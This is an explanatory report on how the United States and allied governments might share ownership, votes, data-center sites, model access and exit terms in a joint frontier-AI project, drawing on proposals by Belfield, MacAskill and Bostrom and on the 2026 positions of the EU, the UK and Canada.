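# How the United States and its allies would share control of a joint AI project

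## What would a joint AI project be, and what would its members bargain over?

A joint AI project would be a single programme to build the most advanced artificial intelligence, owned and overseen by the United States and allied governments together. No such project exists as of December 2026. The idea comes from a handful of policy papers, most of which base their design on an older venture, such as the CERN particle-physics laboratory, the Intelsat satellite network or the F-35 fighter. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill counts a project as international only if the governments of several countries sponsor it and meaningfully oversee it. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people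 can, though other writers set a lower bar.

Frontier AI usually means the most capable models at a given time. Developers make such a model in a training run, a calculation that occupies specialised chips in large data centers for months. Compute refers to these chips and the buildings that house them. The run produces a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute can run the model. Everyone else sends requests to the owner's computers through an interface called an API, which the owner can close.

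Compute is also why anyone thinks of pooling national budgets. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that a frontier training run cost 10 to 100 million dollars, counting only the share of the hardware's lifetime that the run used. He expected the cost to reach 10 to 100 billion dollars within a decade if the trend held. The cluster of linked chips used for the run typically costs about ten times as much as the run itself. His whole case assumes that more compute will keep producing better models. He grants that the case is much weaker if that stops, or if developers learn to train well on smaller, scattered sites.

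### Why own a share when one can buy the service?

A government that wants good AI for its hospitals and tax offices can buy it. Buying costs far less than building, and a customer can switch suppliers. But a customer has little say over what the developer builds, how carefully it tests its models or when it releases them, and the developer's government can stop the sale. The US government did so on 12 June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from accessing two models made by the American company Anthropic. It lifted the order on 30 June.

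Five days after the order, at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, European leaders asked for access. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the Americans that safe use of the best models by European citizens and companies was in the "mutual interest". Diplomats spoke of "trusted partners", countries or companies that would receive the newest models and could use them to strengthen their cyber defences, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). A trusted partner would still be a customer, because it would own nothing and Washington could withdraw the status it had granted.

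MacAskill's reason for joining a project goes beyond security of supply. If the United States builds AGI alone, he argues, other countries will have comparatively little control over it and little claim on its benefits, and at worst they will lose power over their own affairs. Whether this persuades a government depends on what it expects from AI. A finance ministry that expects AI to matter about as much as the internet did will probably prefer to buy access rather than join. The argument for a share depends on the belief that one model, or one developer, may pull decisively ahead of the rest.

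### Belfield's allied partnership

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, calls his version a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI". Its state members would be the United States and allied liberal democracies: the UK, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, and EU countries such as France and the Netherlands. He also lists the companies that already hold most of the chips and skills, from Nvidia, TSMC and ASML in the chip supply chain to Microsoft, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. The F-35 fighter programme seems to him a closer model than CERN. He rejects the popular label "CERN for AI" because CERN does open science with little military use, so it can admit adversaries. The F-35's partner countries fall into three tiers according to what they pay, and a country's tier affects how much technology it receives, which subcontracts it can bid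 for and how early it gets the aircraft. He adds that the programme is notorious for delays and overruns.

Governments would pay mostly with borrowed money, spreading the debt over several treasuries, and companies and large institutional investors would provide the rest of the funding. Private contractors would do the training. In the first phase, the members would agree on a pilot and commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips, since other customers would already have ordered the current generation. They would then build a cluster, train one frontier model on it, and decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger one. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard the buildings, networks and staff.

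Belfield proposes pairing the partnership with a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its parties would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that meet the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Chips go out of date within a few years, so a country denied new ones could not rely on a stockpile. Signing the agreement might be a condition of joining the partnership. Later, chip makers would sell their newest products to the partnership first, and perhaps to nobody else for a time, which would draw in private laboratories without a law against training models on their own. A government that stayed out of both arrangements could be short of chips and have no seat in the partnership. The chip-producing allies would have tied their exports, a large part of their bargaining power, to common rules.

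Belfield considers requiring unanimity, giving each state one vote, and weighting votes by contribution, as the International Monetary Fund does. He finds that each could produce gridlock or leave the US government outvoted, so he thinks it more likely that the US would decide and the other members would hear of its plans or give advice. They could still object or leave, options the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit.

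This is in tension with his case for including allies. He ranks a private, a national and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoidance of racing and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgments and aren't based on measurements. Most of the high marks assume that several governments can restrain a reckless decision, yet in the form he considers most likely, none of them could vote one down. The only remaining restraints are the threat to leave and the difficulty of keeping a secret among many participants.

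MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would write some of the missing restraint into a treaty. The United States would run ordinary business but would need the allies' consent for a few grave decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the plan as work in progress that the organisation does not currently intend to develop further.

### Bostrom's alternative: shares in private laboratories

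A joint project needs a treaty or something close to one. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a model that needs neither. AGI companies would remain private corporations under the law of their host country and would sell shares widely to individuals, pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and governments, including those of rival powers. Bostrom, a philosopher, calls this "basically the status quo", or more precisely an ideal that the status quo roughly approximates.

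Shares need not carry equal votes. In his illustration, every share earns the same kind of profit, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy class A shares, but only citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI could hold classes B and C, and some class C shares would be set aside for founders. Foreigners could receive much of the profit but have little say, or the reverse, depending on how the company divides the classes. He suggests a high cap on any one country's holding, perhaps 20%.

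A foreign government would have means of influence besides its shares. It could regulate the company's products at home and press the US government through diplomacy or any international agreements in force. If the company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits it to a public mission, the foreign government could sue in American courts when the company neglects that mission. As a last resort, it could seize data centers on its soil.

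Bostrom takes the danger of expropriation most seriously. The US government might nationalise a company that had become immensely valuable, tax its profits away or force foreigners to sell their shares. He wants public pledges and, if possible, treaties against this, and he would put some data centers and intellectual property abroad. He also describes a technical safeguard in which several countries each hold a cryptographic key and use it to send regular signed messages to data centers in the United States, whose machines run only as long as enough messages arrive. If nine countries held keys and the machines needed four messages, any six countries could halt them by withholding theirs, but five could not.

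The model would be quicker to set up than a joint project, because company law already exists and private investors supply the money. It also avoids creating an international staff with diplomatic protections, which Bostrom regards as a serious espionage risk. He expects rich and well-connected American shareholders to defend the company's independence more than they would an intergovernmental body's. His fairness argument is less useful to an ally weighing the two, because it compares the model with a nationalised American project and not with one owned by several countries. He estimates a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, of about 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, against 0.96 for a nationalised project in which 4.2% of the world's people own everything.

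The greater weakness is that the host government keeps its power over the company. Washington could still forbid the company to deploy a model or sell it abroad, and Bostrom expects it might. US authorities that screen foreign investment can already cap a foreigner's stake and restrict the votes and information that come with it. A Japanese pension fund with shares in Anthropic would have kept them through June 2026, but Japanese users would still have lost access to the two models.

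### What the laboratory heads asked for in June 2026

The heads of the leading American laboratories have called for a US-led coalition on AI, but not for a joint project. At a closed lunch during the Évian summit on 17 June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged leaders including President Trump to form a coalition that would shape international rules and standards. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* gives the details, citing people who spoke anonymously to the broadcaster CNBC. Amodei wanted cooperation on structured access to frontier models, which lets others use a model under its developer's controls without receiving the weights. He also wanted trade in chips and components that excludes China, and joint work on the risks of AI in cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked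 for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition. The lunch ended without binding commitments.

PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) likened the proposal to a "NATO for AI". The comparison holds for ownership, since most of the forces assigned to NATO belong to its member states, and under the June proposals the models would have stayed with the companies that trained them. Governments would have agreed on tests, customers and the chip trade, but they would not have paid for a training run, owned any part of the result or voted on its release. Pax Silica, the non-binding US-led grouping on AI and its supply chains, is not a joint project in this sense either.

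The initiatives that followed in September 2026 were also about rules. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was working with the other two companies on a self-regulatory body, an idea of Hassabis's modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. A week later, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

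The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), announced on 2 December 2026, comes closer, though the United States is not among its founders. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched it to pool public computing capacity and private investment in one research laboratory, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Private partners have promised 800 million euros over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over a billion euros and the start of work in the second quarter of 2027. By comparison, Belfield estimates that a frontier cluster around 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

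### Equity, votes, sites, access and exit

If Washington and its allies did sit down to found a joint project, they would have five things to settle.

A member's equity is the part of the project it has paid for and owns. Equity determines the member's claim on any returns. The founders could also use it to allocate votes, but they don't have to, as Bostrom's share classes show. The founders would first have to agree on what counts as payment. Belfield expects allies to contribute chip-making capacity, electricity and researchers as well as money, and there is no standard way to convert a power supply in Quebec or a team of engineers in London into shares.

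Voting rules determine which members can start or stop an action. Each member might have one vote, or votes in proportion to its equity (weighted voting), and some might hold a veto, the power to block a decision alone or in a small group. Which decisions go to a vote matters as much as how many votes each member has. A vote on the annual budget is of little use to a government that isn't consulted before a new model is released. A veto can also be built into the hardware. Belfield describes chips that would begin a training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically.

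Sites are where the data centers stand. Belfield wants them close together in the United States because scattered clusters cost more, train models more slowly and are harder to guard. Bostrom would spread them over several countries so that no single government could seize them all.

Members could get access to the finished models in two ways. They might send requests to a central API, which keeps the weights safe and lets the operator cut a member off. Or the project might transfer the weights to a licensed company or agency in each member country, which could adapt the model to local needs and sell access to it there. Belfield compares this second arrangement to an enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations under inspection, because someone would have to check that the licence holders don't pass on copies of the weights or train dangerous abilities into them. Members would also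 have to agree on who gets a new model first, which in Belfield's version is the Americans, as with the F-35.

Exit terms cover whether a departing member gets its money back, keeps the weights it already holds, continues to receive chips, and may join or start a competing project. These terms matter especially to allies without decisive votes, because threatening to leave is their main leverage over the project. That leverage may weaken over time. Before the first cluster is paid for, a departing ally takes its money and its suppliers' goodwill with it. Once a model exists and its weights are in American data centers, the ally may have nothing of value to take.

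## Why would Washington share control at all?

American companies already build the leading models, and private investors pay for them. The United States could probably develop advanced AI without its allies, so a joint project would mean giving up some control over it. The country faced a similar choice in the early 1960s, when it could have set up a satellite network alone but chose joint ownership, largely to win goodwill in the Cold War, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). That study and MacAskill's later note argue that sharing AGI would also serve American interests.

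### Money, people and chips

In his note for Forethought, MacAskill lists cost first among the reasons for Washington to share control. He expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade if current trends hold, and he wants the project to fund runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. The United States would provide 52% of the capital and the other founding members 15% between them, or $520 billion and $150 billion for a trillion-dollar run.

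Sharing costs with allies would save Washington money only if it were otherwise going to pay for the whole project. Today investors and customers carry most of the cost. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking at least 30 billion dollars of private funding in late September 2026, at a valuation of roughly 1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to more than 2 trillion. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also subsidising the government, having put 2.4 billion dollars of tools and computing credits into the consortium for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science. A joint project would be a very large new public expense by comparison, and allies would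 cover part of it. Cost-sharing becomes a serious argument if private investors refuse to pay for the next training run.

Governments can also remove obstacles that money alone doesn't. Belfield and MacAskill both propose that they order chips in advance. MacAskill also suggests that they commission power plants and waive environmental or zoning rules for data centers. But Washington can do most of this at home without consulting anyone.

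On talent, he argues that researchers from allied countries may grow nervous about helping to build AGI if the United States would end up wholly dominant. Some of the best American researchers might also be reluctant to work for a government project, or accept its security rules, unless other countries had a say in it. So far the private laboratories have recruited worldwide without offering any government a role in running them, and American-owned Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The argument would matter more if Washington applied a nationality rule like the one from June 2026 to the laboratories' staff.

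The chip supply is a better reason, because the United States does depend on others for chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of them. Forethought's Intelsat study observes that the United States needs its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites. MacAskill's project, like Belfield's, might get the newest chips first or even exclusively. MacAskill thinks it could also secure fixed quantities, persuade ASML and TSMC to expand, and commit suppliers to stronger cyber-defences. He adds that allies could threaten to withhold supplies if Washington refused to share control.

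His own membership list weakens this argument. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, so the government with jurisdiction over TSMC's main factories would have no founder's rights. Belfield's version includes Taiwan.

Washington is also trying to secure the supply chain without sharing control. In June 2026 it announced initiatives to expand the Pax Silica consortium (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). In August the State Department launched a programme to speed trade in AI-related materials with allies (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026). As long as such arrangements secure the supply of chips, American officials have little reason to offer allies votes in exchange for them.

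### Legitimacy abroad and a check at home

According to Forethought's study, international governance would make American AGI more legitimate to allies and other countries, and might increase its market power. Even an administration that cares little about international approval may care about sales. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies". If allied governments came to see American models as a tool of foreign control, some would buy less. A share in the project might reassure them, but so might a reliable contract, which would require Washington to give up far less control.

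The last reason for sharing control is to protect Americans from their own government, which could use sole control of AGI against them. MacAskill gives two reasons why a coalition of democracies is less likely to use AGI against its own citizens. Each member fears domination by the others and will therefore demand safeguards. And since few democratic leaders want to be dictators, the median leader in a group is less likely to want this than one leader drawn at random.

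To illustrate how much the second reason could matter, suppose that one leader in ten would abuse such power. The risk with a single government is then 10%. If nine governments had equal votes and their leaders' inclinations were independent, the chance that at least five had such leaders would be about one in 1,100. Neither condition would hold in practice. Democracies can turn to the same kind of politics at the same time. MacAskill's plan also does not give its members equal votes, so the protection would cover only the decisions that need allied consent.

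A check of this kind benefits American voters, Congress and whichever party is out of power, but it also faces a political difficulty, because the president would have to propose limits on their own power. Having several competing laboratories already provides some protection against concentrated power, because no one person controls all of them. MacAskill accepts that a single project carries a greater risk of such concentration than well-regulated private development.

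### How the price depends on what leaders expect

MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if leaders in Washington take seriously the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. They might then expect algorithms to become 100,000 times more efficient within a year, and the economy to double every year. But he thinks they are more likely to believe that AI will matter about as much as electricity, flight or the internet did.

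A small model shows what changes between them. Let *V* be the value to the United States of success, *p* its chance of success alone and *q* the chance in a joint project. Let *k* be the fraction of the value it would keep after sharing, and *c* the money that allies contribute. Sharing pays if

*kqV* + *c* > *pV*.

Suppose the United States would have a 60% chance of success alone and would keep 80% of the value in a joint project. If allied money is worth a tenth of the prize, the joint project needs a chance of success above 62.5% to be the better choice for Washington. If the prize is so large that the money is negligible by comparison, it needs a chance above 75%.

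This fits MacAskill's remark that cost-sharing matters comparatively more under the ordinary view. Leaders who hold that view might offer allies cheap access, a share of the profits and perhaps an advisory board in return for money. They would have little reason to offer a veto over releasing a model, since they don't expect any release to be catastrophic.

Leaders who expect an intelligence explosion would give up far more for anything that improved their chances, such as a guaranteed supply of chips or a few months to slow down and test a model. They would also have to take allied threats more seriously, because governments that expect to lose all power may take risks they would never take over a trade dispute. Washington might then accept an allied veto on a few grave decisions. But higher stakes also make sole control more valuable, so they do not favour sharing by themselves. In the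 model, *V* multiplies both sides, and the decision depends on whether partners raise the chance of success by enough. MacAskill's prediction therefore depends on how much the allies can help or hurt an American project. He replies that the threats might not need to be very credible, because Washington would have to concede little under his plan.

### The case for going alone

Security is the most concrete objection to sharing control. Every government with access to the weights adds staff, networks and contractors through which a copy could leak. MacAskill concedes that more participants could make security harder. He proposes, "if technically feasible", encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founding members so that no government could use its part alone. API access adds much less risk, which is an argument for offering allies that instead of ownership.

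Joint decisions would also be slower. MacAskill worries that bureaucracy could let a competitor overtake the project or lead to incompetent handling of a dangerous model. Setting up the project could also take a long time. Congress passed the law behind Intelsat in August 1962, and the first agreements followed in 1964. Forethought's study describes that pace as fast, but developers can now produce several generations of models in two years.

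Partners might also dilute the American lead. An official who believes that the United States will reach AGI first whatever its allies do would see each concession as giving something up for nothing. The satellite precedent doesn't show that Washington would have to share control of AI. The United States needed foreign consent for satellites because, at a minimum, other countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them. It might not need that consent for AI, since a model can serve foreign customers from data centers in Virginia.

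### What Washington offers allies now

Washington might let an ally buy American products, use the newest models, or have a say in how companies build and release those models. Current policy is mostly to sell products.

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, is a strategy for dominance. In a passage quoted by Chiang, President Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged" global leadership in AI. Another part of the plan treats allies as customers. As MeriTalk reported, it instructed the departments of Commerce and State to work with industry on "secure, full-stack AI export packages" for them. A full-stack package contains everything from chips to finished applications.

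The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out the rules for the resulting export programme. An American company must lead each group of companies, and the group must offer hardware, data pipelines, models, security and applications together. The rules presume that at least 51% of the hardware's value is American, and Americans must normally own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model. If a model's weights are public, an American company can satisfy the ownership rule by installing, adapting and supporting the model.

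Allied companies may join these groups. In exceptional cases, an allied company may lead the hardware layer or supply the model as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only in a package for its home country. A French company with a closed model could supply it for a package sold in France, but not for one sold in Poland. The Commerce Department decides whether such an exception serves the American national interest.

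Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June, and in November the department chose the first 33 groups. By then the government had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because Trump had ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a menu, and the sellers get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal finance, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Under the April rules, a group's selection does not guarantee an export licence, so a foreign ministry could choose a package and still have to wait for Washington's permission to receive it.

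The programme may not even do much for American influence. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use it as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. The largest sales also don't depend on whether the buyer is a democracy. In November 2026 Washington agreed to let tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips go to Qatar, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

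The administration says this kind of trade helps the buyer become independent. At a summit in India in February 2026, its delegation offered allies "sovereign AI technologies" and rejected global governance, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). A country that runs an American model in its own data center gains some protection from interruption but no influence over the next model.

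President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that the companies agreed to: controls on each model during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord contains no sale or offer of access. It is voluntary and creates no new regulation, though its text allows that laws might eventually follow. Trump called it morally binding.

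The auditors report to company boards, and no allied government signed the accord or can enforce it, though allies may still benefit if the audits make the models safer. A president who asks American companies to police themselves is unlikely to give Japan or Germany oversight of them.

### Treaty, statute or signature

If a president did want a joint project, the Constitution would make a treaty difficult, because two-thirds of the senators present must approve it (67 if all of them vote). In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a UN convention on the rights of disabled people, which fell short of two-thirds, so it failed. The Democrats won both houses in November 2026 but are well short of two-thirds of the Senate, so a treaty would need many Republican votes.

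Congress can instead approve an international agreement by ordinary law, with a majority in each house and the president's signature, although opponents in the Senate can often force a vote that needs 60 senators. The United States joined the International Monetary Fund this way in 1945. An ordinary law would suit a joint project, which needs legislation anyway because only Congress can appropriate the money. Legislation would also be needed to bind American companies. MacAskill's draft treaty forbids members to train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without the project's approval, but a promise between governments would not by itself stop an American company from training one.

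A president can also sign an executive agreement without a new vote in Congress. This might be enough to promise export licences, since existing law lets the executive branch grant them, but it would not be enough to fund a data center. It also gives allies little security, because the next president can cancel it. Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris climate agreement by executive action in 2016. Trump took it out, Joe Biden brought it back in, and Trump took it out again.

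Senate approval doesn't make an agreement permanent either. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking Congress. Allies could ask for a law like the one Congress passed for NATO in December 2023, which bars a president from leaving the alliance without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested that law.

Intelsat's history suggests that it is practical to pass legislation before making an international agreement. Congress created COMSAT, a private company with three presidential appointees among its fifteen directors, to work with other countries on a satellite system. The international agreement came two years later, so American negotiators already had a company to put into the joint venture and a mandate from Congress to do it.

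### The laboratories own the models

COMSAT was a new company, so Congress could write its purpose into law. The AI laboratories already have shareholders, customers and models. Washington doesn't own Anthropic's weights, for example, so it cannot offer allies a share in them.

Even Washington's right to inspect frontier models is weak. A review of these models that followed an executive order of 2 June 2026 relies on a voluntary framework. The government had not published that framework by 9 September, when the Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) called for its release.

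Taking the companies over would be expensive and legally risky. The government must pay just compensation for private property it takes, and OpenAI and Anthropic together would cost more than 3 trillion dollars at the valuations they were seeking in September. A president would also need authority from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills without it.

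MacAskill, like Belfield, would leave the training to private contractors. The project would own the models they built for it, and companies would be attracted by the promise of much larger training runs. This avoids taking over the companies, but one that expects to be worth $2 trillion on its own may prefer to keep what it builds. It might also accept the contract and keep training a stronger model for itself, unless Congress had outlawed that.

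## What do the EU, the UK and Canada want?

None of these governments has published terms for joining a joint project, since nobody has offered them one. The best evidence of what they want is what they asked of Washington in 2026 and what they pay for at home. Their spending can be compared with what they would owe under MacAskill's plan for Forethought, in which the eight founders other than the United States would pay $150 billion of a trillion-dollar training run, or about $19 billion each if they split it equally.

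### The EU's gigafactories

The EU fears depending on foreign technology. Its Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) estimates that the EU relies on outside countries for more than 80% of its key digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. At the Évian summit, President Macron called the American order of June 2026 a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Newsday (2026). He pressed the United States to share frontier AI with other democracies and wanted their security and cyber agencies to work together directly, but neither request involved owning part of an American model. As insurance, he promised more French money for the French AI industry.

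The EU's largest AI programme is a plan for up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centers for training and running models. EuroHPC, the EU body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, opened the tender on 30 July 2026. Four sites must have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). If all seven are built, they will have at least 600,000 chips in total. By comparison, Anthropic alone arranged in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. Europe is starting from a much lower base. JUPITER, the German machine that EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) places among the world's ten most powerful, has about 24,000 chips.

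The headline budget is 30 billion euros, with up to 10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least 20 billion from private investors. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) notes that the public part shrank over 18 months, and compares the total with the more than 700 billion dollars that five American companies may spend in 2026 alone. Of the 10 billion in public money, the EU has firmly committed only about 1 billion, which the participating states must at least match. Another 4 billion depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments have not yet agreed. The firm public money could therefore be as little as 2 billion euros. Even the full 10 billion, spread over several years and seven sites, would not cover one founder's equal share of a trillion-dollar run.

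This money would not buy ownership either. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that private partners pay for construction, while the EU promises to buy computing time worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment and participating states promise to buy at least as much again. The EU would therefore be a customer of the gigafactories. The other large customers could be American cloud companies, and the tender's sovereignty conditions need not apply to the services they sell from these sites. The chips will also be American, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*.

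The EU's AI gigafactory tender has already been delayed twice. Bids were first due on 12 November 2026. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that Brussels had moved the deadline to 3 December because no bids had arrived. Two weeks later EuroHPC moved the deadline for one of the tender's two lots again, to 4 February 2027. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), member states needed time to finish their national budgets and commit funds. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) had scheduled a selection for early 2027 and working sites within 18 months, so the first would open around the second half of 2028 if there are no further delays.

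Even so, the gigafactories would matter in a negotiation, because they could exceed the limit of 10²⁷ operations in MacAskill's treaty. A chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and an efficient training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a site with 100,000 such chips would reach the limit in about four months. By signing, the EU would give up the option of training models above the limit, which it could soon have if it also had a laboratory able to use the machines. The European Future AI Initiative aims to create such a laboratory.

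The EU would also bring the project a research base, ASML's lithography machines and a market of about 450 million people. Macron warned at Évian that American AI companies could lose value if they cut foreign customers off at will.

### The AI Act as a condition

The EU has already written some of what it would demand into its AI Act of 2024. The Act covers any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer trained it. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the weights against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

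That threshold is a hundredth of the one in MacAskill's treaty, so every model the project built would exceed it. The Commission would have some power over the project's European sales even if the EU owned no shares. That power has two limits. The Act exempts AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes, which would probably include some of the project's most important work. Governments also often grant international organisations immunity from national courts and regulators, and a treaty could give the project the same immunity. European negotiators would want the treaty to exclude anything sold in Europe from that immunity.

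The US government is likely to resist a rule that lets the EU delay a model's release after the project's members have approved it. The EU might offer to accept the project's safety tests as proof of compliance if European inspectors took part in them. The project would then avoid testing every model twice, and the Commission could learn about the models before release without relying only on the developer's paperwork.

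### Who would hold Europe's seat?

MacAskill includes Germany and the Netherlands as founders because the chip industry needs them, but he leaves out France. He invites the EU to join later as a non-founding member. Belfield gives France and the Netherlands as examples of allies, but not Germany. Under MacAskill's plan, France would have much less control than the founders. Only founders would receive a fragment of the encrypted weights and access to the switches that shut the data centers down, and the most serious decisions would need the agreement of two-thirds of them. The EU's position would be unclear even if it joined later, because it could buy equity but the plan reserves votes and board seats for countries.

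The governments that were left out and those that were let in also want different things. France has Mistral, the best-known European developer of large models, and has long wanted technology that does not depend on Washington. It at first opposed the EU's participation in Pax Silica. Yet Brookings notes that Mistral relies increasingly on Nvidia's hardware and on financing and customers from Microsoft. Germany has large industrial companies that would use AI in their factories but, so far, no developer of Mistral's standing. It has shown more interest in trusted foreign suppliers, including Canadian ones. The Netherlands has no large model developer to protect either. Its government published the September call for mandatory testing, and much of its influence in the field comes from ASML. A French negotiator would probably fight over which company trains the models, while a Dutch one would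 care more about export rules.

Member states also compete over who hosts the computers, whose national champion leads and who pays, according to Brookings. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reported that 18 of the 27 member states, including France and Germany, had signed the joint purchasing agreement when the gigafactory tender opened. One bid deals with the competition over sites by splitting a single gigafactory among several countries. Nokia and four partners would put parts of it in Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a Swedish town they have yet to choose, according to Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*. Belfield's warning about scattered clusters would apply to this bid.

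The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the whole EU on 25 June 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), which gives it a recent precedent for speaking on behalf of all member states. But the declaration required none of them to hand over money or secrets. ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is a stronger precedent. Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community, holds one seat there for its members and pays about 45% of the construction cost.

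EU law gives the Commission a further argument. MacAskill's treaty would require its signatories to cut off AI-related trade with any country that trains large models without permission. Germany and the Netherlands could not promise this on their own, even for countries outside the EU, because the EU controls their trade policy. Cutting off trade with another EU member would be harder still. If Mistral trained a model above the limit and the French government allowed it, the treaty would require Germany to ban AI trade with France, which the rules of the single market forbid. Germany and the Netherlands could hardly sign that clause unless France and the Commission were bound by it too.

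The European Commission could not represent the EU alone, because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state and the EU has no intelligence service to guard the model weights or share threat reports. A workable European seat would need both the Commission, for trade and the market, and national governments, for security.

It is also unclear whether Washington would let Europe keep its own programme. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter to 35 governments, reported by Reuters in August 2026, which says that commitment to Pax Silica rules out membership in "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organisation, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. But the wording is broad enough to cover a shared European laboratory, so the EU would want written agreement that the European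 Future AI Initiative could continue.

### The UK: a right to test

Britain's most useful asset in negotiations over a joint project is probably its AI Security Institute. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and has advertised its budget as £66 million a year. Its staff test frontier models, often before release, for abilities such as planning cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. American companies voluntarily give it early access.

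In 2026 the Trump administration asked developers including OpenAI and Anthropic to stop sharing unreleased models with the institute. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration later reversed this. The companies can cooperate with London again, but the episode shows that Washington can end the arrangement with a request. In a joint project the UK would therefore want a legal right to early testing. A founder's vote on releasing a model would be of little use to British ministers if their own experts hadn't examined the model.

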